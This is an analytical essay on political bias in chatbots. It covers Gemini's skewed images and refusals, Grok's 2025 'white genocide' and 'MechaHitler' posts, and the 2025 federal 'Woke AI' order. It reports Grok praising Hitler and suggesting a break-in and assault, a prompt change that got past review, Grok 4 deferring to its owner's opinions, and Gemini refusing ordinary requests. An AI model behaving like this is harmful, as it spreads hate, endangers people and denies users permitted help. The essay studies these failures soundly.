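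A later, more direct reply was that the question is misleadingly worded. It implies that an AI is always aligned to someone, so people forget that it might be aligned only to itself. It also implies a contest, when the real issue could be how to distribute enormous abundance.

The first point is a good one. A company can put all its effort into choosing the right values, but that effort is wasted if the model ends up with others. The second point doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide who gets how much of the abundance.

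Yudkowsky and those who share his outlook are exasperated when they warn that everyone is about to die and listeners ask, as they often do, who will be in charge. If nobody can give a powerful AI any chosen goal, it is premature to argue about which goal to give it. But Yudkowsky also believes that the future will be worth little unless human values shape it, which makes it important whose values those are. Stalin's values were human too, so human control may be necessary for a good outcome, but it isn't sufficient.

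Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter widened the definition of failure to include an AI that enforced specifically "western" values, as well as one that killed people for disagreeing. The commenter hoped to find enough overlap among human values across the world to make people cooperate noticeably more, and was not ready to accept that none existed. This is an aspiration, but it treats the question of whom AI should be aligned with as part of the problem.

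The Dispatch raised a doubt that none of these answers addresses. Companies want to build systems that discover things no human knows, but the truth may conflict with human preferences. Religious authorities objected to the finding that the Earth goes round the Sun, and a system perfectly aligned with the preferences of that time would have withheld it.

The order of priority makes little difference for chatbots that people already use, since a company has to choose their values before theorists have finished. Leslie observed that technology companies describe alignment as matching AI to the values of humanity, while Google had worried only about outputs that a cultural progressive might find offensive. He wanted companies to compare their staff's outlook with the median user's. They would still have to decide which population to take the median from, because the median American and the median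 user of a worldwide product would give different answers about religion or the family.

### Where the two fields overlap

Mowshowitz ran into the same difficulty when he considered Mitchell's design for honouring what users want. When a user asks for "a doctor" without giving details, the system needs a default, and he noted that people would find it hard to agree on which "dream world" it should show. The default could match the current mix of doctors in the user's country or in the world, or a mix the company would prefer. He did not think refusing to answer avoided the problem, because a refusal is itself an answer and can "speak volumes". He would still have accepted a chatbot that bluntly declined to make value judgments, provided it did so every time.

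A month after the controversy, Mowshowitz (2024) argued in *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for The New York Times, that it was increasingly important to watch chatbots' political attitudes. He used Gemini as the leading example. Political bias in current products is a standard topic of AI ethics, but he found it hard to leave the subject to that field because he thought it had handled it so badly.

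Alignment researchers have gone further by proposing a way to choose between answers to a disputed question. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, even if it also represents other views. Researchers then choose the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. If 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of the first answer, and 60% of each side approve of the second, both answers average 60%, but the second wins because its lowest approval is 60% rather than 30%.

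The rule would have caught the lopsided answers about having children, since people who wanted large families would have rated them very low. It would have been the wrong test for the images of German soldiers, which should be judged on historical accuracy rather than approval. Someone would also have to decide which groups count as sides. The Center for Human-Compatible AI accepts that the result won't always be ideal and recommends the method as a democratic default when nobody knows of a better approach.

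Some people concerned with extinction had rejected a strict separation long before this. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in 2019 that the usual division into near-term and long-term problems hid much common ground. Language models have since made the overlap easier to see, because a model that can insult a user today could help someone make a weapon once it is more capable.

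The separation does hold for much of the research. Someone looking for signs that a model is scheming needs different skills from someone counting the women in pictures of engineers, and may hold very different beliefs about what AI will soon be able to do. A safety researcher can also put off most political questions for longer than an ethicist can, because nearly everyone opposes human extinction, while people disagree sharply about how a picture of a chief executive should look.

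The distinction between alignment and AI ethics does not hold inside a company's training process. Google trained Gemini under one set of content policies, and had outsiders test for both biological weapons and demeaning portrayals of groups under one programme. Staff who train a model to refuse must decide what counts as harm, and how many innocent requests they will let it refuse to prevent that harm. The model may then refuse both a biologist with a legitimate question about a virus and a user who wants a picture of a white family.

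## Grok in 2025: a failure in the opposite political direction

Elon Musk, who owned the competing AI company xAI, was one of Gemini's loudest critics in February 2024. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta quotes his claim that the pictures had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Musk was already promoting xAI's chatbot, Grok, as the alternative to politically correct AI. But in July 2025, xAI apologised for posts in which Grok praised Hitler. This suggests that staff politics doesn't fully explain Gemini's failure, since a company run by someone with Musk's politics also failed to build the chatbot he wanted.

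Grok had disappointed Musk long before that. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of its "woke" answers, Musk blamed the internet text that xAI had trained it on, according to Lee's (2025) Bloomberg column, *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*. Retraining is slow and expensive, so xAI took to editing the system prompt, according to *MechaHitler*, 80,000 Hours' video about the July posts. In February 2025 Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction against such answers, but with a little prodding, users still got Grok to suggest that Trump should die.

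Days later, users found another new line in Grok's prompt, an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone and Musk was not involved. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The excuse is odd because the instruction protected xAI's owner, so it's easier to imagine someone writing it to please Musk than out of habits learned at OpenAI.

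### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X, which answers users who tag it, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The term refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this happened when a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. DiResta describes Grok lecturing on the same subject in response to a video of a kitten playing at a sink.

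Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The day before the replies began, he shared a picture of white crosses along a South African road and said they commemorated murdered white farmers.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement that Gizmodo printed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever did it had got round the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It didn't name the person or release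 the wording.

The instruction made Grok raise the subject, but Grok did not consistently endorse the claim. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok acknowledged that credible sources, including a South African court, had debunked it. Whoever made the change may have wanted to spread the claim, but Grok brought it up unprompted with baseball fans and then told them it lacked evidence.

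The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality*, guesses that an employee told Grok it believed in the genocide and was happy to mention it, without realising that this would affect every conversation. If so, the instruction, like Gemini's reported rule about ethnicity, lacked a sensible condition for when to apply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that models "ultimately" express what their creators tell them to. But some of Grok's replies called the genocide claim debunked, which counts against putting the conclusion so strongly.

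### The "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The Decoder reported that he had recently described a plan to retrain it on statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI also changed the published prompt over the holiday weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

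On 9 July, Mowshowitz observed in *No, Grok, No* that the early results were partisan, though plausibly what Musk wanted. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered yes and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, but it answered no to the same question about Republicans.

On Tuesday 8 July the replies became far worse. A troll account with a Jewish surname had celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok drew attention to the surname with the words "every damn time", a far-right catchphrase, and when a user asked which historical figure would be best able to deal with the problem, it answered Hitler. Jewish Insider also reported that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and offered detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and assaulting him. xAI switched off Grok's text replies that afternoon. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started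 calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims.

xAI later blamed different instructions. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update had added a set of retired instructions to what the bot received. They stayed there for 16 hours. xAI said that the language model itself was a separate matter, and that its intention was for Grok to give "helpful and truthful responses", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes.

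xAI tested Grok's instructions to find which lines had caused the problem, and Willison quotes its findings. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer. A third asked for engaging, human-like replies.

If a user writes to Grok in the style of a neo-Nazi forum, the second line tells Grok to match that style, and the first removes a reason for holding back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next answer has more of the same language to match. Before xAI explained itself, Mowshowitz had similarly suggested that a model that has started producing antisemitic text will predict what a writer of such text would say next. 80,000 Hours adds that Grok could search X while answering and may have found its own most scandalous posts there.

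xAI had started publishing Grok's prompt in May as a remedy, but this gave no warning of the harmful instructions. According to 80,000 Hours, those instructions were a shelved version that the software supplied silently, so someone who read only the published prompt would not have seen them.

### Whether the prompt was really to blame

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the posts resulted from "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning had played no part. Mowshowitz noted that, by all reports up to then, Grok had behaved this way only in its public account on X, not in private use. This supports Lim's explanation, because it suggests that the cause was probably specific to that account, much as the comparison with ImageFX pointed to the software around Google's image generator.

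The rest of the explanation relies on xAI's own account, and the company had reason to blame a bug rather than a flaw in a model it was about to sell to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz did not believe that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the posts on its own. He was confident that adding it to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not produce anything similar, and he presumed that fine-tuning had contributed. Goedecke also thought training was probably responsible. Experts who spoke to The American Prospect (2025) thought Musk was almost certainly using fine-tuning, the system prompt or both to move Grok to the right.

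Mowshowitz and Goedecke wrote before xAI named the other lines, which were more dangerous than the one Mowshowitz had seen. Mowshowitz's point still has some merit, because a well-trained chatbot should refuse to match the tone of a Nazi, and Grok's training evidently hadn't made it refuse reliably.

Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, sometimes searched for what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence suggests that nobody at xAI had planned this. In an explanation that Willison quotes, xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, because xAI had made it, looked up the views of the company or its owner. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

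### Musk's search for the middle

On 12 July, soon after Grok's replies returned, Musk wrote on X that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid both woke libtard cuck and mechahitler". He had spent several hours trying to do so with the system prompt, and now thought the problem lay in the text used to train the underlying model. The next day, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and "not much in the middle".

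Safety writers had been saying for years that a company can't simply tell a model what character to have, and now Grok's owner was complaining of the same difficulty. Several hours of work on a prompt is a weak attempt, though. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that prompting a model against its training turns it into a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He thought the right method was careful fine-tuning on perhaps thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions. Mowshowitz agreed that the problem was a matter of skill and "highly avoidable", but added that when people say a problem only needs skill, it usually persists.

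Goedecke argues that small political adjustments can overshoot because of how fine-tuning works. A base model is trained on writing by many kinds of people, and fine-tuning selects a character from among them. Traits that often occur together in human writing tend to be selected together, so a company that trains for mildly right-wing answers may also get some far-right ones. He cites the experiment in which training on insecure code made a model malicious in other ways. If xAI's own account is right, however, this was a risk the company faced but not the cause of what happened on 8 July.

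In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman blamed Grok's failure on right-wing politics. He wrote that chatbots mostly summarise expert opinion on subjects such as climate change and tax cuts, and that Republicans reject that opinion, so the only way to move Grok to the right was to make it accept conspiracy theories. He said he had no technical expertise. His argument may explain why Grok kept contradicting Musk on matters of fact, but it can't explain such failures in general, because Gemini produced historically inaccurate images when Google pushed it to the left.

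### What the two explanations predict

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both treated Grok's July posts as an alignment failure. James Medlock, a commentator on X, had written that they looked like an alignment success, given what Musk posted on the site. Yudkowsky called this "over-cynical", saying that a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions and alienated powerful people. Mowshowitz agreed, although he expected he would have found Musk's actual aim rather vile. Some of Mowshowitz's readers had made the same argument about Gemini as Medlock made about Grok.

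80,000 Hours compared Grok with Tay and Sydney, two earlier Microsoft chatbots that had also failed publicly. Most comparisons with Gemini came from outside the safety community. DiResta wrote in May that xAI had done what Musk accused Google of doing, and called on companies to disclose their prompts and political adjustments. Lee thought the causes were alike but the remedies were opposite, since Gemini needed more knowledge and Grok would have to "feign ignorance". Goedecke thought both companies had overshot, in opposite directions, because a model's character is hard to control. None of the three set out what the capture explanation would have predicted for xAI.

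In its simplest form, that explanation predicts that different people will make a different product, one that they like. Musk, xAI's owner, detested "woke" AI, and his staff knew it. Lee quotes a worker who told Business Insider that they seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Yet Grok kept giving answers that Musk found too left-wing, and then gave some so far to the right that xAI had to delete them. The control-failure explanation fits this case better because it predicts misses on both sides.

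But politics clearly influenced which mistakes xAI made. The February and May instructions concerned Musk's reputation and South Africa, and Google would have been unlikely to write a rule about offending the politically correct. The accident of 7 July could only activate those lines because someone at xAI had written them. Thompson's version of the capture explanation, which blamed the company's culture for the rule but not for every result, fits xAI just as well. An owner's politics can also shape a product more directly than a faction of employees can.

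Grok's failure therefore refutes only the idea that replacing the staff is enough to make a model neutral. It doesn't prove that Google lacked control of Gemini, because two companies can fail for different reasons. xAI was also unusually hasty. 80,000 Hours could find only two dedicated safety researchers there, and reports that xAI released Grok 4 within about a week of the final training run. A more careful company with Musk's politics might have come closer to what he wanted.

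### Tests of political even-handedness

Researchers have also measured how chatbots ordinarily handle politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (May 2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. People saw most models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant and xAI's the second strongest, while Google's were the closest to neutral. The study predates the July changes to Grok. It also measures impressions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. Still, under a simple capture explanation, Google's models should have seemed more slanted than xAI's.

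Anthropic tested something closer to the lopsided pairs that users had found in Gemini. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political sides. A model might have to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and then for the Republican one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough.

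| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used one of its own models to grade both its own products and its competitors', so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, Google's and xAI's models scored roughly the same by this measure, within two years of Gemini's images and within months of Grok's posts. That makes the political middle ground look easier to reach than Musk had found it in July, at least for a model answering ordinary requests.

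If xAI is right that the harmful instructions were in the software connecting the model to X, a test like this would still have missed the "MechaHitler" posts, because Anthropic tested only the model.

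## How the episode entered the campaign against "woke AI"

Republican politicians had been citing Gemini's pictures since February 2024, often with a claim about who was responsible for them. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the American government to buy only politically neutral chatbots, and the first example in his order was Gemini's pictures of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order was already in place when Anthropic published its test of even-handedness that November.

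### From the New York Post to Congress

Musk's attacks on Google gave the pictures a large audience on X. The New York Post put them on its cover with the headline "History messin'", and House Republicans reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", as Platformer reported that week. Platformer guessed that the subject would eventually come up at a congressional hearing.

Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, demanded on Saturday 2 March that Google's parent company, Alphabet, hand over all its communications with the federal government by 17 March, according to Mediaite's *Jim Jordan Vows To Get To The Bottom Of ‘Woke’ Google AI* (2024). He announced on X that House Republicans wanted to know "what role US government had in developing woke Gemini AI", assuming that it had played one. Uproxx (2024), relaying the New York Post, said the suspicion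 was that Gemini's team might have been following a Biden White House rule that AI must advance "equity".

Brian Chau made a similar accusation when he claimed that Google's technical report tied Gemini's bias to Biden's executive order of October 2023. Jordan was more cautious in that he asked for documents and didn't claim to have found one. No known evidence connects his letter to Chau's article, and he could have reached the idea without it, because Biden's order was public and discussed equity at length. The timing weakens both accusations. OpenAI began adding words about race and sex to users' image requests in July 2022, fifteen months before Biden signed the order, so AI companies didn't need the order to come up with the practice.

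Jordan widened the inquiry a year later, with Trump back in office. Semafor reported that on 6 March 2025 he subpoenaed Alphabet for communications from or about the executive branch and gave it until 28 March to respond. The same month he asked sixteen technology companies, including Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Musk's xAI, about their dealings with the Biden administration. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* calls these requests letters, while Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls them subpoenas. The requests went back five years and concerned efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

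Those two phrases come from AI ethics, where they usually refer to things like hiring software that rejects women. Jordan treated them as possible signs that officials had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech. Conservatives had already accused social media companies of using their content rules to silence the right, and Gemini gave them a vivid new example. *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, also draws a parallel between the complaints about social media and AI.

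### Vance's speech in Paris

In January 2025 Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI that called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to foreign governments on 11 February, in his *Remarks* (2025) to the AI Action Summit in Paris. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

About nine minutes in, Vance said that companies with an established lead were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should find out whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He then complained that governments, businesses and non-profits had promoted "downright ahistorical social agendas through AI". His examples were image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and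 that the doughboys, the American soldiers of the First World War, were women. He didn't name Google, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* identified the picture of Washington as Gemini's.

Vance never explained how these two complaints were connected. The most likely link is his warning moments earlier against letting huge companies dominate AI and use it to "censor or control users' thoughts". On that view, a large company uses safety rules to keep out competitors and uses its chatbot to spread its opinions.

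Mowshowitz had warned in 2024 that anger about Gemini would spill over onto AI safety, and Vance raised the two subjects within a minute of each other. However, Vance did not call safety regulation woke. He objected that it protected incumbents, an argument that did not depend on the Gemini episode.

### The executive order of July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. The order opens with a polemical statement of purpose, then sets fairly restrained rules for federal agencies.

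The statement of purpose attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It defines DEI broadly enough to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and using concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. Three examples follow:

- One "major AI model" gave historical figures, such as popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, the wrong race or sex.
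- "Another AI model" refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.
- A model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order names no company, but its first example plainly describes Gemini. The second resembles the way Gemini refused some requests but not equivalent ones, so the drafters may have treated one product as two.

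The rules allow agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

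These rules cover only federal purchasing. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to everyone else behave. It directed the White House budget office to write detailed guidance that would account for technical limitations, let companies comply in different ways, and make exceptions for national security systems. Companies could meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. If a company broke its contract and didn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

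If a company sold an agency a chatbot with the diversity instruction that users extracted from Gemini, disclosing the instruction would help the company a great deal but might not protect it completely. The second principle forbids encoding judgments that users can't see, so the company couldn't keep the instruction secret. Publishing it would satisfy that part of the principle, but the agency could still object that the chatbot manipulated its answers in favour of DEI, or that a picture of a Black soldier in the German army of 1943 failed the test of historical accuracy.

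### The order's explanation of the pictures

According to the order, Gemini changed the historical figures "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is the capture explanation, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

Google did have a policy of showing varied people, and calling that a DEI requirement is mostly a matter of taste. The order's word "trained" is more doubtful, because software probably added terms to users' requests, which requires no training. The drafters could cite Solana's account of a fine-tuned rewriting model, or Google's statement that it had "tuned" the feature. The refusals probably did come from training, but the order lists them as a separate example.

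The claim that Google put DEI ahead of accuracy implies that someone weighed one against the other. But the instruction that users extracted doesn't mention accuracy, and Google said it had not wanted historically inaccurate pictures. This evidence fits an oversight better than a deliberate choice to sacrifice accuracy. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available".

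Michigan Public reports that, according to AI scholars, there is no proof that anyone intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. This is a fair objection to the order's general picture of the industry, but it doesn't fully clear Google, which certainly intended its rule about showing varied people.

The order's remedy suits the likely cause of the pictures, a written instruction, better than it suits training, the cause given in the preamble. Disclosing a written instruction would have exposed the fault to anyone who thought of trying a historical example. If training had caused the pictures, reading the system prompt would have revealed little, because training changes a model's weights, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding those where practicable.

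The order also only partly covers its own leading example. It applies to large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses", but the pictures came from Imagen 2, a diffusion model that generates images. An agency that had bought the whole Gemini product could have applied the rules to the chatbot that rewrote the requests, but the order left agencies to consider whether the principles should apply to image generators.

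### How Rufo and Sacks defined "woke AI"

Christopher Rufo, the activist who had popularised the conservative campaign against critical race theory, described his part in the order in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute. By his account, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, contacted him several weeks before the signing to ask how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. Sacks confirmed this on X, writing that there was "only one person to call" when people asked him how to define "woke".

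In City Journal, Rufo wrote that he had "an inside view" and worked with officials to define the problem. On X, he described his contribution as "some minor input" on defining woke AI and identifying DEI in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems. Neither account shows which words in the order were his, although the concepts listed in the preamble closely resemble the subjects he had campaigned on for years.

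Rufo described the problem as "capture". He argued that since the riots of 2020 the public had watched "woke" ideas spread through institutions and degrade them, and that the same thing was now happening to software. His article uses Anthropic as its example and doesn't mention Gemini. Anthropic had published a "constitution", a set of written principles it uses to train its Claude models. Rufo objected that the principles drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and on "several concepts borrowed from critical race theory", which he did not identify. He concluded that Anthropic had "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI".

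Rufo also predicted that the most contested fight over AI would be about its "alignment", meaning whether developers would align models "with an ideological agenda, or with America's national interest". He addressed only the political half of the alignment problem, which is the choice of values, and assumed that companies could embed the values they chose and get a model that holds them. Safety researchers doubt this assumption, and xAI's failure to get the Grok that Musk wanted had been in the news that month.

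Rufo's position also contains a tension. He wrote that every AI system must rest on some set of values, so the only question is which one. If so, neutrality is also a choice of values, and a model aligned with the American national interest has an ideology too. The order doesn't call for such a model. It also doesn't ban the concepts on Rufo's list, which appear only in the preamble, though he presented them as reasons the federal government would refuse to do business with a company.

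### How far the commentators' arguments travelled

People in the White House clearly knew about the pictures. According to Michigan Public, developing policies against such episodes had become a focus for Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser. It is much harder to show that anyone there had absorbed what the 2024 commentators wrote about the cause.

The order includes the capture explanation, but Rufo was applying a theory he already held about universities and government offices. Nothing connects the text to Thompson or Silver. Marc Andreessen, who saw "deliberate bias" in Gemini and other systems, is a more plausible influence. Krishnan had been a partner at his investment firm, and *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) traced the outlook of Sacks and his colleagues to Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. These links show a shared circle and enthusiasm for building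 AI quickly, but they don't establish that Andreessen's remarks about Gemini shaped the order.

The control-failure explanation had almost no influence on the order, which is written as if companies can make their models do what they intend, and restricts what they may intend. The one exception is a line telling the budget office to account for technical limitations. The order also calls DEI an "existential threat" to "reliable AI", a phrase safety writers use for human extinction.

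The order resembles something from the safety debate only on disclosure. Mowshowitz had half-jokingly proposed in 2024 that large companies publish their hidden instructions. Carmack had asked for the same thing, as had DiResta after Grok's "white genocide" replies. The order allows an ideological judgment if users can readily find out about it, and accepts a published system prompt as one way of complying. No known document shows that its drafters got this from Mowshowitz.

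Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, is the best candidate for a personal link. Rufo's post congratulated him, along with Sacks and Krishnan, on the order. In October 2024, Ball had written an article for TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. They called on the leading companies to disclose, among other things, the goals and principles they train their models to follow. The order's disclosure provision resembles this proposal, but nobody has shown that Ball wrote it, and the article was about oversight of powerful AI, not images like Gemini's.

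Safety arguments did better in the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day. It called for a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised" that this was included at all. Under the plan, the federal standards institute was also to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to AI risk. The administration could therefore attack AI ethics and fund alignment research in the same plan, which is close to the separation of the two that Mowshowitz had wanted in 2024.

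Goldman saw less of a distinction. She wrote that supporters of rapid development had almost entirely displaced both the ethics experts and the extinction-risk researchers who worked on policy under Biden. She thought either group was more likely to return because something went wrong than because it had won an argument.

### Whether the government can require neutrality

In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025), Mowshowitz judged the order mild as written. He disliked its name but approved of its limit to federal purchasing. He also liked that it told agencies to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy and did not require companies to meet an official standard of fairness. He thought disclosure made compliance "really easy" and expected no change in what agencies bought. The truth-seeking principle seemed to him a better argument against OpenAI's o3, which he considered a liar, than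 against anything ideological.

Mowshowitz was less sure that the White House had thought through neutrality. He thought almost every model comes out centre-left and modestly libertarian in most situations because all of them learn from the same internet and the same reality. He saw this as the result when developers do not deliberately adjust a model's politics. A company that wanted its model to seem neutral to conservatives might therefore have to make the kind of adjustment that the order forbids. He also feared that each party would insist on its own idea of an unbiased model and that no company could satisfy both.

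R Street, a free-market think tank, also worried that definitions would change with each administration. It quoted Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, saying that "having the government decide what those principles mean in practice" is where things get "hairy". It also complained that the order never defines "top-down ideological bias", but that phrase comes from the Action Plan and does not appear in the order.

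Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) called the policy "coerced ideological compliance" and compared it to China's requirement that AI follow Communist Party doctrine. Its best evidence was that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots ranked Trump last of the past five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey accused them of disregarding "objective historical facts", though the ranking is a matter of opinion. He wasn't acting under the order, but the case shows how an official might use a vague demand for truth. The paper didn't discuss the disclosure provision, which makes the federal policy much less coercive than Brookings suggested.

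Mowshowitz quotes an exchange about the same danger between Nick Moran and the policy lawyer Mackenzie Arnold. Moran pointed out that the order's preamble counts "transgenderism" as part of DEI, and asked what would then count as a truthful answer on that subject. Arnold, who found the two principles reasonable, replied that extending "truthfulness" so far would be a major overreach, and wanted the budget office to rule it out. The office's later guidance repeated the order's definition of truth-seeking and did not settle the question.

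The fullest legal analysis is *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* (2025) by Alan Rozenshtein, a professor at the University of Minnesota. He concluded that the order was probably constitutional because it sets specifications for a product, and a government may decide what it wants to buy. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services while refusing to pay for any that discussed abortion. But a government may not use its money to control what a contractor says elsewhere, and the Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting HIV pledge to oppose prostitution.

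Rozenshtein gave two reasons why the rule need not change what the public gets, even if a developer can't afford to build a separate model for the government. Companies can fine-tune a single base model differently for different customers, which is not trivial but is much easier than building two models. And a company that can comply by publishing documents hardly needs to change its model.

He also defended a limited form of neutrality. "Strong" neutrality, or having no viewpoint at all, is impossible because every choice of training data and feedback builds in some values. "Weak" neutrality means only that a chatbot shouldn't take firm, unsolicited stands on contested questions, at least without making clear that it is doing so. People can tell an open-minded conversationalist from an activist, and a government may reasonably prefer the first. Gemini would fail this weaker test because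 it readily argued for having no children but not for having a large family. The test doesn't help decide what race a doctor should be when the prompt doesn't specify one, since the image generator has to draw someone.

Rozenshtein thought the order had a "split personality" because it opened with culture-war rhetoric for Trump's supporters and then set out workable policy. He noted that the preamble focused on left-wing excesses and left out Grok's. He approved of the order only if the administration followed the text and did not use its purchasing power to punish companies it considered too left-wing.

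Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber-security official, defended the kind of work the order condemned. In *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm*, Stewart Gloster (2025) argued that recognising bias in data is part of making a system accurate. Amazon, for example, abandoned recruitment software that filtered out qualified candidates from underrepresented groups. She accepted that Gemini was "a real design failure" in which a sound aim had distorted the truth, but she blamed Google's rush to market and denied any "underlying ideological program". She argued that a government ban on whole concepts makes the distortion permanent, whereas a company can test and correct an overcorrection.

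She had made the same argument about release pressure as Mowshowitz without citing him, although she came from the opposite camp. Her account of the order is less reliable. She quoted it as barring any system that "exhibits political or ideological bias", but those words do not appear in it. The order also doesn't ban any concept from a model's training.

### From the order to contract terms

The Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December, three weeks late. The document repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", and it does not mention popes or Vikings.

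The guidance requires agencies to ask every seller of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more assurance may ask for further information, such as system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with state or foreign regulations. Agencies should treat the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

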